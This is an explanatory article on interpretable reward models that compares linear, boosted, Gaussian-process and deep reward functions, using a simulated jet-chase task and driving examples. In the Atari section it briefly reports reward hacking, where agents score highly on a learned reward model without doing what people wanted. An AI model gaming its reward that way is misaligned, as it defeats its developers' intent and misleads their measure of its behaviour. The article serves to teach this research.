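# Interpretable reward models: between linear rewards and deep networks

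## Learning a reward function, and what it means to read one

A reward model is a function, learned from human or AI feedback, that scores what an AI system does. Developers use it in reinforcement learning, where the system acts, the reward model scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the system to earn higher scores. For a simple goal, a programmer can write the scoring rule by hand, such as one point for each game won. Many people can recognize a smooth landing or a helpful answer, but hardly anyone could write down a rule for scoring one.

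A reward model is interpretable, or readable, if a person can read its parts and work out what it rewards and why a case got its score. Most reward models are not interpretable. The ones that score chatbot answers are neural networks with between 350 million and roughly 70 billion adjustable numbers, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). Researchers working on interpretable reward models look for functions that people can read and that still fit what people want.

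### States, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a series of time steps. At each step the learning system, or agent, is in a state, takes an action, and moves to a new state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions, and a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The reward function $R$ assigns each step a number, its reward, usually based on features, which are measured or computed properties of the step such as a speed or an angle. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, and the agent learns a policy that maximizes the expected return. Often the sum discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward $h$ steps ahead by $\gamma^h$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1.

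An aircraft task from Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, makes a good running example. In "Chase", a simulated jet follows a second jet that turns at random, for 20 steps of about a second each. A cut-down version needs only two features, the follower's distance $x$ from the leader (0 to 60) and its altitude $a$:

$$R(x,a) = \begin{cases} -100 & \text{if } a < 50 \\ -|x-20| & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

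A follower at distance 20 and altitude 80 gets 0, the best possible reward. At distance 35 it gets −15. At altitude 45 it gets −100, wherever the leader is. (The original function also has terms for line of sight and roll, and it adds the altitude penalty to the other terms instead of replacing them.)

Bewley and colleagues spent several hours hand-tuning the rewards for Chase and two related tasks until the flying looked right. They say the difficulty and "seeming arbitrariness" of this work are why one would rather learn a reward from people.

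### Learning from demonstrations and from comparisons

One way to learn a reward function is to watch an expert. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides this field into behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain them. Inferring the reward takes more work, but the result can be reused when circumstances change. In one of the paper's examples, engineers recovered the reward behind an expert's choice of footsteps for a four-legged robot, and the planner could then use that reward on different terrain.

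Learning from demonstrations requires someone who can do the task. A person who can't steer a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape may still see at once which of two attempts went better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses such comparisons to learn a reward function. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and either picked the better clip, called a tie or declined to compare. Each answer took three to five seconds. A neural network learned to predict the answers while the agent trained on the network's scores and the contractors compared clips of the agent's newest behaviour. Between 15 minutes and five hours of human feedback was enough for most of the simulated-robot and Atari tasks tested. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which nobody had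 a ready-made reward function.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A comparison says which clip won and gives no score. To get from one to the other, the learner has to assume something about how scores produce choices. The usual assumption is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength $p$, and a judge picks item $i$ over item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, rewards enter when one writes each strength as the exponential of a score, $p_i = e^{G_i}$. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{G_i}$ then gives

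$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{G_i}}{e^{G_i}+e^{G_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(G_i-G_j)}},$$

which is the logistic function of the difference in score. For trajectories, $G$ is the return. For a language model the "trajectory" is a prompt with its answer, and $G$ is a single number for the pair.

Learning then means choosing the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. Each comparison contributes a loss of $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the candidate function assigns to the person's actual choice, and the learner minimises the total. This is logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it.

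Suppose two three-step flights both stay safely above altitude 50. The first has distances 20, 21 and 22, so its return is 0 − 1 − 2 = −3. The second has distances 21, 22 and 22, so its return is −5. The difference is 2, so the model predicts that a judge prefers the first flight with probability $1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$. The loss is $-\ln 0.88 \approx 0.13$ if the judge picks the first flight and about 2.13 if the judge picks the second. A reward function that scored the flights equally would have a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ either way. If judges choose the first flight 88% of the time, the true function has an average loss of only 0.37, so the fitting procedure favours it over the one that scores the flights equally.

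That calculation used only the difference between the two returns. Adding 10 to the reward of every step raises both returns by 30 without changing any prediction. The zero point of a learned reward is therefore arbitrary, at least when the compared trajectories have equal length, so a negative reward doesn't necessarily mean disapproval.

In 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* still describes this design as the standard for chatbots. The reward model is a pretrained language model in which the part that predicts the next word is replaced with a linear layer that outputs one number.

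Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, dispute the assumption that people judge a clip by its summed reward. They imagine one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, and another in which a car escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum, because the scrape lowers the second clip's reward and the crash would come after the first clip ends. Most people would surely prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, the amount by which the actions in a clip fall short of the best ones available. They collected human preferences in a grid-world driving task and found that regret predicted them better than summed reward did, and that the rewards learned with it led to better policies. One grid world is weak evidence about aircraft or chatbots.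 They also prove a more general result, that under the summed-reward assumption even unlimited data can fail to identify a reward with the right optimal policies, for instance when each clip is a single step long.

The second gap, which matters more for reading a reward function, is that a preference label records which option won but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) makes this point about chatbot answers, where the label does not show which qualities decided the comparison or how much each counted. Suppose a pilot prefers a flight that was both higher and closer to the leader. A function that rewards height and one that rewards closeness both fit the label. If height and closeness go together throughout the data, the loss cannot distinguish between the two functions.

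### Why read the reward before training on it

Bewley and colleagues observe that a learned reward function is at once an explanation of human preferences, a norm for the agent, and the causal link between the two. Suppose the fitted function rewards height. As an explanation, the function is a claim that pilots prefer height, and a pilot can say if that is wrong. As a norm, it directs the agent to climb. Because it is also the causal link, a mistake about pilots' preferences makes the agent climb. Someone who reads the function can catch the mistake before the agent acts on it.

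The obvious alternative is to train an agent on the learned reward and watch what it does. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) lists several drawbacks. Training can take a lot of computation, which makes it slow to compare several candidate rewards. If the agent performs badly, it is unclear whether the reward or the training procedure was at fault. The test also covers only the environments it was run in, although a main reason to learn a reward is to use it in new ones. Measuring the distance between the learned reward and the true one isn't possible either, because people learn rewards when they have no true one to compare with. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) concludes that judging whether a reward matches what people want is largely a problem of interpretability.

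Accurate predictions on held-out data don't show that a model is safe to act on either. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, retells the case of a medical model that assigned a lower risk of death from pneumonia to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, but those patients survived more often because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. Reward models always carry this risk, because they are used to change the behaviour they score.

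Methods like that of Christiano and colleagues keep refitting the reward while the agent learns, so someone who reads the reward model before training has to reread it as it changes.

### What counts as reading

Lipton complained that "interpretability" had no agreed technical meaning, and ten years later *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined. Both works split it into the same three properties. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the parameters and calculate the output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step of the calculation has its own meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it provably reaches a unique solution. For someone who wants to know what a reward model rewards, simulatability and decomposability matter most, and the two-line Chase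 function has both.

No family of models is automatically interpretable. Lipton points out that a linear model with thousands of weights, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a single weight can be misleading. For example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

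It also matters how much of the model one is trying to understand. Global interpretability means following the model's whole logic to all its possible outputs, and local interpretability means understanding one particular decision. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the decision tree as the classic example of a globally interpretable model. In the Chase example, "this step got −15 because the distance was 35" is a correct local explanation, but it leaves out altitude. A reader who saw a thousand such explanations, all from flights above 50, would still miss the most important thing in the function. Global explanations can be hard to find even when the formula is simple. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that for linear models it is computationally harder to find the smallest set of features that suffices to explain the model everywhere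 than the smallest set that suffices for one input.

A model can be readable by construction, because its designers restricted its form in advance, or it can be opaque and come with a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for models that are readable by construction. Rudin reasons that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. The explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. It may also use different features from the model. For example, if a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal record, a well-fitting explanation can make it appear to use race, because race correlates with both.

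Rudin's worry that explanations can differ from the model they explain is stronger for rewards, because an agent seeks high scores and may find them exactly where the two differ. But her argument applies only to approximate explanations. Jenner and Gleave rewrite a learned reward as a simpler one that ranks all policies in the same order, which loses nothing that matters to an ideal learner. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) favors post hoc methods because restricting a reward to a readable form can hurt performance. Rudin calls the conflict between accuracy and readability a myth, and experiments on rewards bear on this disagreement.

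### Expressive or readable

A learning method searches a function class, such as all linear functions of the given features, and returns the reward function in that class that fits the comparisons best. The expressivity of a class is the range of preferences its members can represent, exactly or closely. If no member comes close to representing what people want, the method cannot learn a reward function that does, however many comparisons it gets.

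Bewley and colleagues write that earlier work used either linear models, which have "very limited expressivity", or deep neural networks, "which resist human interpretation". A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so a linear model for the two-feature Chase task has two weights to read. Their baseline network, with 30 input features and 256 units in each layer, has more than 70,000. Christiano and colleagues used deep networks for Atari games because there were no hand-built features to attach readable weights to. Several other classes of model lie between these extremes, including the decision trees that Bewley and colleagues propose.

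The Chase reward is a fair test for any of them because it has two features that are common in ordinary preferences. The first is a best value in the middle of a range. Distance 20 is better than both 0 and 60, so more distance is good up to a point and bad after it. The second is a condition that overrides everything else. Every step below altitude 50 earns −100 regardless of distance, while the worst step above 50 earns −40.

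That override holds for single steps, but the agent maximises the sum of rewards over a flight. A flight with 19 perfect steps and one dip below 50 has a return of −100. A flight that stays safely high but trails at distance 60 for all 20 steps has a return of −800. The flight that broke the altitude limit therefore scores far higher than the one that kept it. An engineer who meant "never fly below 50" has written a weaker rule, and can find that out by hand before training an agent.

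## Linear reward models and what they cannot express

Most early methods for learning rewards searched the linear class. A designer lists $k$ features of a state, $\phi_1$ to $\phi_k$, and the learner finds one weight for each:

$$R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s) = w\cdot\phi(s).$$

The weights stay the same from step to step, so they come out of the sum over a trajectory:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t) = w\cdot\sum_t \gamma^t\phi(s_t).$$

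The return therefore depends only on a trajectory's feature totals, which is the source of both the advantages and the failures of linear rewards. For example, if distance is the only feature and there is no discounting, a flight with distances 20, 21 and 22 gets the same return as every other three-step flight whose distances total 63.

### Matching an expert's feature totals

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) use the example of highway driving. They could drive, but did not believe they could write down how to weigh a safe following distance against a preferred lane or a reasonable speed. They therefore used a demonstration instead of specifying the weights by hand.

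They define the feature expectations $\mu(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ as the discounted feature totals it produces on average. The expected return of the policy is then $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. Suppose the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. Its expected return is then within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's under every weight vector whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The learner doesn't have to know which of those vectors the expert had in mind. The algorithm looks for such a policy as follows:

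1. Pick any policy and measure its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most $\varepsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise train an optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

At the end, the designer either watches the collected policies and picks one, or has the program mix them so that their average matches the expert.

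Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features and not on the number of states. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the expert with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations. This is a worst-case bound and a very loose one. For 15 features, a tolerance of 5% of the largest possible return and 95% confidence, it comes to about 77,000 demonstrations. Their driving experiment had 15 features and used a single demonstration, two minutes long.

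In a second experiment, the agent moved on a 128 by 128 grid divided into 64 square regions with one feature each. The learner needed only a few expert trajectories to come close to the expert's performance, far fewer than methods that copied the expert's actions. The true reward was linear in the 64 features by design, so the experiment shows how well the method works when its main assumption holds.

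The driving experiment is more useful for someone who wants to read a reward. One of the authors drove a simulated car in five styles, and the learner imitated each recognizably. The table gives some of the weights behind three of the learned policies. The "nice" driver avoids collisions and prefers the right lane, then the middle, then the left, with leaving the road as its last choice. The "nasty" driver hits as many cars as possible. The third driver stays in the middle lane and ignores other cars.

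| Style | Collision | Off road, left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off road, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | −0.077 | −0.044 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 | −0.004 |
| Nasty | 0.234 | −0.110 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 | −0.006 |
| Middle lane | 0.009 | −0.011 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 | −0.015 |

A reader with no training in machine learning can see that the second driver is dangerous, because the weight on collisions is positive. This is what people hope for from a readable reward. But the weights can also mislead. The driver in the third row spent the whole two minutes in the middle lane, so the demonstration contains no evidence of how this driver ranks the alternatives. Taken literally, though, the weights mean that the driver would much rather leave the road (−0.011 or −0.015) than use the right lane (−0.510). In the first row, the weights barely show the driver's preference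 for the middle lane over the left (0.0078 against 0.0077).

Abbeel and Ng say that their theory makes guarantees only about the policy's performance, not about the weights. This difficulty affects all learning from demonstrations. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that many reward functions explain any given behaviour, including the one that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal.

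### Learning the weights from comparisons

Comparison questions can cover alternatives that a demonstrator never tried. Under the Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward, the probability that a person prefers trajectory $A$ to trajectory $B$ is the logistic function of $w\cdot(\Phi_A-\Phi_B)$, where $\Phi$ denotes a trajectory's feature totals. If people never made mistakes, each answer would rule out all the weight vectors on one side of a plane. Ten questions that each halved the remaining volume of possible weight vectors would leave less than a thousandth of the original volume.

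Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues choose their questions in this way in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017). Their program generates the pair of trajectories whose comparison should remove the most volume from the space of possible weights. It keeps a probability distribution over the weights, so a mistaken answer makes the correct weights less likely without excluding them. In a simulated driving task, this method reached the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not generate new trajectories for them. They ask for comparisons instead of scores because people find it hard to say how much reward a trajectory should get.

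Each answer still carries little information. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) call learning from preferences alone very inefficient for this reason, and they combine preferences with demonstrations.

Linearity makes the model easy to fit. The loss $-\log P$ is a convex function of the weights, so every local minimum is a global minimum. Two people who fit the same comparisons will get the same predictions.

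They may not get the same weights, though. A weight is an exchange rate. If each unit of distance lowers the reward by 1 and each degree of roll lowers it by 5, one degree of roll is as bad as five units of distance. Reading weights this way requires knowing the units, since measuring distance in kilometres instead of metres multiplies its weight by a thousand. The features must also vary separately in the data. If height and closeness, from the earlier example, are always equal on some common scale, the weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) all give the same predictions, and the last pair wrongly suggests that pilots dislike closeness.

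### Two flights that no weights can tell apart

Now give a linear learner the Chase task, with distance $x$ and altitude $a$ as its features and a constant $b$:

$$R(x,a) = w_x x + w_a a + b.$$

Hold the altitude at 80. Since 20 lies halfway between 0 and 40,

$$R(20) = \tfrac12 R(0) + \tfrac12 R(40)$$

for every choice of weights. An average can't be larger than both of the numbers that go into it, so no linear reward makes distance 20 better than both 0 and 40. The true rewards are 0 at distance 20 and −20 at each of the other two.

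The same thing happens with whole flights. One follower holds distance 20 for all 20 steps. Another alternates between 0 and 40, spending ten steps at each. Both flights have a total distance of 400, so every linear reward gives them equal returns. Under the true reward the first averages 0 a step and the second −20, for returns of 0 and −400. The Bradley–Terry model turns equal returns into a predicted preference of 50%, and a million more comparisons would not move it. (A real jet could not jump 40 units in a second, but a slow weave around distance 20 has the same total.)

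Sensible answers can mislead such a learner. In the earlier example, the two flights had distances 20, 21, 22 and 21, 22, 22. Judges prefer the first 88% of the time, and its total is 2 lower, which suggests a weight of −1 on distance. For the mirror images of these flights, 20, 19, 18 and 19, 18, 18, judges again prefer the first 88% of the time, but its total is 2 higher, which suggests a weight of +1. With equal numbers of both comparisons, the best single weight is 0. The fitted model then predicts a 50% chance for each flight in every comparison, with a loss of 0.69, compared with 0.37 for the true function. A person who reads that weight would conclude that pilots don't care about distance, when they care about it a great deal.

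Uneven data would give distance a nonzero weight and make the agent worse, because a linear function over a range of values is always highest at one end. The agent would score best at distance 0, on top of the leader, if the weight were negative, and at distance 60 if it were positive.

A linear reward fails on altitude in a different way. At distance 20, falling from altitude 51 to 49 lowers the reward by 100. A linear reward needs a weight of 50 per unit of altitude to reproduce that drop, but then climbing from 60 to 62 also raises the reward by 100. The agent would fly as high as it could and largely ignore the leader.

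### Weighted sums over objectives

The features in a linear reward are often objectives themselves, such as speed and care. Suppose a delivery robot can work in three ways, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and care. The first is fast but breaks everything, the second is careful but too slow to deliver anything, and the third is mediocre at both. Most owners would choose the third.

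No weighted sum picks the third option, as long as more speed and more care both count as good. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the three options score $10w_1$, $10w_2$ and $4(w_1+w_2)$. The larger of the first two is at least their average, $5(w_1+w_2)$, which is more than $4(w_1+w_2)$. Changing the weights can switch the robot from one extreme to the other, but it never makes the robot choose the compromise. A nonlinear rule that scores each option by the lower of its two objective values picks the third, which scores 4 while the others score 0.

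A standard answer to this is to have the robot toss a coin each morning to choose between the first way of working and the second. It then averages (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both objectives. Abbeel and Ng mix policies in this way, with one random choice at the start of each trajectory. The feature expectations of the mixture are the weighted average of those of its component policies.

Whether the coin flip works depends on what the owner cares about. If the two scores measure money for two charities and only the yearly totals matter, the coin flip is better than the compromise, so the linear reward correctly rejects (4, 4). If every delivery has to be acceptable, the coin flip fails, because half the parcels arrive broken and the other half don't arrive.

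The linear reward doesn't favor the coin flip either. With both weights equal to 1, the two extremes and every mixture of them score 10, so training can just as well end at one extreme. In apprenticeship learning, the mixing comes from trying to match the expert, and this can also go wrong. If an expert works in the third way every day, a learner that spends 40% of its days on the first way, 40% on the second and 20% doing nothing, at (0, 0), also averages (4, 4). It passes Abbeel and Ng's test perfectly without ever doing what the expert did.

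### Experiments with boosted and Gaussian process rewards

Researchers in robotics met these limits early. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich learn a linear map from features to costs (negative rewards) that makes a demonstrated route optimal. Training favours weights under which the demonstration beats the alternatives by a margin. In a follow-up, *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues call linearity in a fixed set of features arguably the method's most restrictive assumption, and add a procedure that builds new features.

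The procedure fits the linear costs and runs the planner. Where the planner's route differs from the human's, the procedure trains a small classifier to tell places on one route from places on the other. It then adds the classifier's output as a new feature and repeats the process. Since the classifiers are nonlinear, the resulting cost is a nonlinear function of the original features.

The researchers tested the boosted method against a linear one on routes that a person had drawn on overhead images of outdoor terrain. The only inputs were the grey level of the image, five blurred copies of it, and a constant. The linear method learned only a nearly uniform cost, so its planner drew straight lines. The boosted method, using regression trees with ten leaves, came close to the human routes on terrain outside its training data. It also beat a linear model with extra features designed by hand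 for those images. The researchers could see from a map of the first feature it built that the feature was largely a road detector. If roads in such images are neither the darkest nor the brightest thing, the linear model had the distance-20 problem again.

A second test used 301 examples from several kilometres of off-road driving by an experienced operator. After a few rounds of boosting, the learned costs reproduced the operator's paths better than a cost function that engineers had tuned over weeks of field testing. The learner started from the engineers' feature maps, so the result depended partly on their work.

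Boosting doesn't always help. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) compared several methods on a simulated highway with many irrelevant features. The paper's own method, FIRL, also constructs features but can tell which are relevant. The table gives the results for a "lawful" driver, who does not speed in the right lane.

| Method | Actions predicted wrongly | Distance from expert's feature expectations | Average speed |
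|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.410 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| Maximum margin planning, linear | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| Maximum margin planning, boosted | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 |

The boosted version did no better than the linear one, and both drove at less than half the expert's speed. Levine and colleagues then started boosting with a single relevant feature, an indicator for the slowest speed. The average speed rose to 2.410, the same as the expert's, but the policy still sped in the right lane at times, which a lawful driver avoids. A policy can therefore match an aggregate such as average speed without following the expert's rule.

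The same three researchers later replaced the weighted sum altogether. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, model the reward as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. Their measure of similarity between two states with features $x_i$ and $x_j$ is

$$k(x_i,x_j) = \beta\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_f \lambda_f\,(x_{if}-x_{jf})^2\Big).$$

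The learner fits a relevance $\lambda_f$ for each feature $f$, along with reward values at a selection of states, and interpolates the reward everywhere else. A person can read off which features matter, because a feature with $\lambda_f$ near zero makes no difference to the reward. But the relevances don't show whether more of a feature is good or bad, or where its best value lies, so one has to plot the reward function to find out.

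One test used a 32 by 32 grid scattered with coloured objects. A cell had a positive reward if it was within three cells of colour 1 and within two cells of colour 2, a negative reward if it met only the first condition, and zero otherwise. No linear reward over those two conditions can represent this, because being near colour 1 lowers the reward when colour 2 is far away but raises it when colour 2 is close, and a weighted sum must change the reward by the same amount in both cases.

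From 16 or more eight-step demonstrations, the Gaussian process learned rewards that performed as well as the true one, including on new grids. Maximum entropy, a linear method, improved with more data but performed worse throughout. With 32 demonstrations, the Gaussian process maintained its performance as the number of colours rose to twelve. Twelve colours give 768 yes-or-no features, of which the true reward uses two.

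In a highway version, the driver goes as fast as possible but slows down near police. With yes-or-no features, the Gaussian process was only modestly better than the earlier methods on the training road, but much better on new roads. The earlier methods had found rewards that produced reasonable driving on the training road without capturing what the driver was trying to do.

Two details weaken these results as evidence for nonlinear rewards. Levine and colleagues say that they chose tasks that are hard for linear methods, and that they would expect a linear method to do about as well when someone already knows the right features. They also report that the linear maximum entropy method consistently beat the boosted one, so on those tasks a realistic model of the expert helped more than a richer class of rewards. The maximum entropy method assumes that the expert makes mistakes, with better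 paths exponentially more likely than worse ones, whereas the boosted method assumes a perfect expert.

The extra flexibility requires more computation and data. The Gaussian process fit has local optima, and with one form of the similarity function the researchers had to restart the search from several random points to find a good one. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) write that robot designers must choose between highly structured rewards, such as linear ones over predefined features, and less structured rewards that need a tremendous amount of data.

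### Is every reward linear in the right features?

The proofs above don't require a linear model to use raw distance and altitude as its features. As Abbeel and Ng point out, any reward function on finitely many states is linear if each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. Each state's reward is then the weight on its feature.

The reply is correct, but in the Chase task it removes nearly all the advantages of linear models. The 61 whole-number distances and 100 altitudes require 6,100 weights. Under Abbeel and Ng's bound, guaranteeing a given accuracy then takes more than 8,000 times as many demonstrations as with two features. Each comparison provides information only about the states it contains, so evidence that pilots dislike altitudes 44 and 46 has no effect on the weights for 45. The reader also has to find the altitude rule in a table of 6,100 numbers,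 much as one would in a scatter plot.

Better features avoid all this. Let $\phi_1$ be $|x-20|$ when the altitude is at least 50 and 0 otherwise, and let $\phi_2$ be 1 below altitude 50 and 0 otherwise. Then

$$R = -\phi_1 - 100\,\phi_2$$

is exactly the Chase reward, with two weights that anyone can read. But whoever wrote those features already knew that the best distance is 20 and the lowest safe altitude is 50. Those two numbers were most of what there was to learn. A designer who guessed 25 and wrote $|x-25|$ would get a model whose best distance is 25 or, with the opposite sign, whose worst distance is 25. No weight moves the peak to 20.

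A compromise is to supply both $x$ and $x^2$ and let the learner place the peak. Since $-(x-20)^2 = 40x - x^2 - 400$, weights of 40 on $x$ and −1 on $x^2$ put the peak at 20, although the shape is a little off. But the weights are now hard to interpret separately. The +40 on distance looks like a strong preference for being far away, and a reader has to combine it with the −1 to find the peak. The two features are also strongly correlated, at 0.97 if distances are spread evenly from 0 to 60, so small changes in the data can move both weights a lot.

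So the difficulty has moved from finding the weights to choosing the features, which people usually supply. Ratliff and colleagues found that choosing them well takes substantial effort. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known application in which researchers learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features. For a chatbot, a language model can supply the features by scoring each answer on criteria stated in words. Features of the current state cannot express some tasks, such as "visit A, then B", unless the state also records what has already happened.

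### When a feature is missing

Abbeel and Ng show that if the features are incomplete, so that the true reward is a linear part plus some remainder, the learned policy falls short of the expert by at most an amount proportional to the largest remainder in any state. They call this graceful degradation, which is an accurate description when the missing feature has little effect on the reward.

A reward model for the Chase task that omits altitude gives the same score to two followers at distance 20, one at altitude 80 and the other at 45. Their true rewards are 0 and −100, so any shared score is wrong by at least 50 for one of them, which is half the range of rewards.

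The learner also attributes the effect of altitude to the features it has, which is worse than ignoring altitude. Suppose its only feature is the distance error $|x-20|$, and a pilot compares a moment at distance 30 and altitude 60 with one at distance 20 and altitude 45. The pilot prefers the first because the second is dangerously low. Since the first has an error of 10 and the second an error of 0, fitting this answer shifts the weight towards rewarding errors. If enough of the low flights in the data were also well positioned, the weight changes sign and the agent learns to avoid the distance that pilots like best.

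An engineer can sometimes tell from the fit that a linear model is missing something. If pilots give the same answers when they see the same pairs again, but the best linear model still predicts those answers little better than a coin flip, noise in the answers doesn't explain the model's errors.

That check fails when the low flights in the data were also the badly positioned ones. Distance error then predicts the pilots' answers very well and its weight has the right sign, but the model does not penalize the agent for flying below altitude 50. A pilot can still read the linear model's list of inputs and see that altitude is missing.

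## Deep reward models and the errors they hide

A deep neural network learns its own features from the comparisons, whereas linear methods need someone to choose them. The network is made of layers of units. Each unit adds up the previous layer's outputs with learned weights and applies a simple nonlinear function, and the last layer turns the results into a reward. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired, so it can represent a reward that is highest in the middle of an input's range.

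### Two standard designs

In one design, the network scores a moment of behaviour. For Atari games, Christiano and colleagues used a network that takes the last four screen images and outputs a reward. Earlier researchers on preference learning had assumed that the reward was linear in hand-coded features and had worked on continuous tasks with four degrees of freedom, whereas Christiano and colleagues used simulated robots with dozens.

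On the robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent beat ordinary reinforcement learning at the driving game Enduro but never got past the first level of Qbert. A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added demonstrations. Without access to the game score, its agents beat an imitation baseline in seven of nine games and reached superhuman scores in two. The paper also reports some reward hacking, where an agent scores high on the reward model without doing what people wanted.

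The other design is the chatbot reward model described earlier, a language model with a linear layer on top. According to Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, developers typically start from a model that has already learned to answer prompts from human demonstrations. The network processes a prompt and its answer, and its final layer produces a list of numbers $h$. The reward is

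$$r = w\cdot h + b.$$

This is a linear reward model with $h$ as its features. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examines one widely used model in which $h$ has 4,096 entries and comes out of 32 layers. Anyone can download the model and print the 4,096 weights, but they are hard to interpret because the entries of $h$, which the 32 layers learned to compute, don't have headings like "collision" and "left lane" that made the driving weights in the earlier table readable.

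The weights don't even have a fixed meaning relative to one another. Suppose two entries $h_1$ and $h_2$ both have weight 1, so both features matter equally. Replacing them with their sum and difference, weighted 1 and 0, leaves every score unchanged, but the difference now appears irrelevant.

The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, as in Chase. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that it can also differ from prompt to prompt, because each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt. A score of 8 on one prompt and 3 on another is therefore not evidence that the first answer is better.

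### A network that anyone can read

Networks are not unreadable just because they are nonlinear. The most common nonlinear function is $\max(0,z)$, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Two such units are enough for the distance term of the Chase reward:

$$-|x-20| = -\max(0,\,x-20) - \max(0,\,20-x).$$

At distance 35, the first unit outputs 15 and the second outputs 0, so the reward is −15. At distance 5, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 15. A reader could label the first unit "too far" and the second "too close".

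The altitude rule takes two more units. For whole-number altitudes,

$$u = \max(0,\,50-a) - \max(0,\,49-a)$$

is 1 below altitude 50 and 0 from 50 upwards. The complete reward from the running example is then

$$R = -\max(0,\,x-20-40u) - \max(0,\,20-x-40u) - 100u.$$

When the follower is too low, $u=1$, and subtracting 40 switches off both distance units, because no distance in the task differs from 20 by more than 40. This leaves only the −100. A network with four working units, plus a fifth that passes $x$ to the second layer, can therefore represent the override, which no linear model can. A patient reader can check this network by hand.

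Training has no reason to end up with this network, because the loss depends only on the predictions. Suppose the first layer instead contains the units

$$p = \max(0,\,x+a), \qquad q = \max(0,\,x-a+100).$$

With altitudes from 0 to 99, neither $p$ nor $q$ is ever cut off at 0, so $x-20 = \tfrac12(p+q)-70$ and $50-a = \tfrac12(q-p)$. The next layers can therefore compute exactly the same reward from $p$ and $q$ as from $x$ and $a$. But $p$ rises when the follower is far away or high up, and $q$ rises when it is far away or low down, neither of which matches a preference that any pilot has. Both units also feed into both rules, so a reader has to trace $p$ through the rest of the network to find out what it does.

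This can be done with algebra for two mixed units, but it is hopeless with the 70,000 weights of Bewley and colleagues' baseline network, let alone the 340 billion of Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, one of the language reward models that Nadaf lists.

### Accurate on the test, wrong in use

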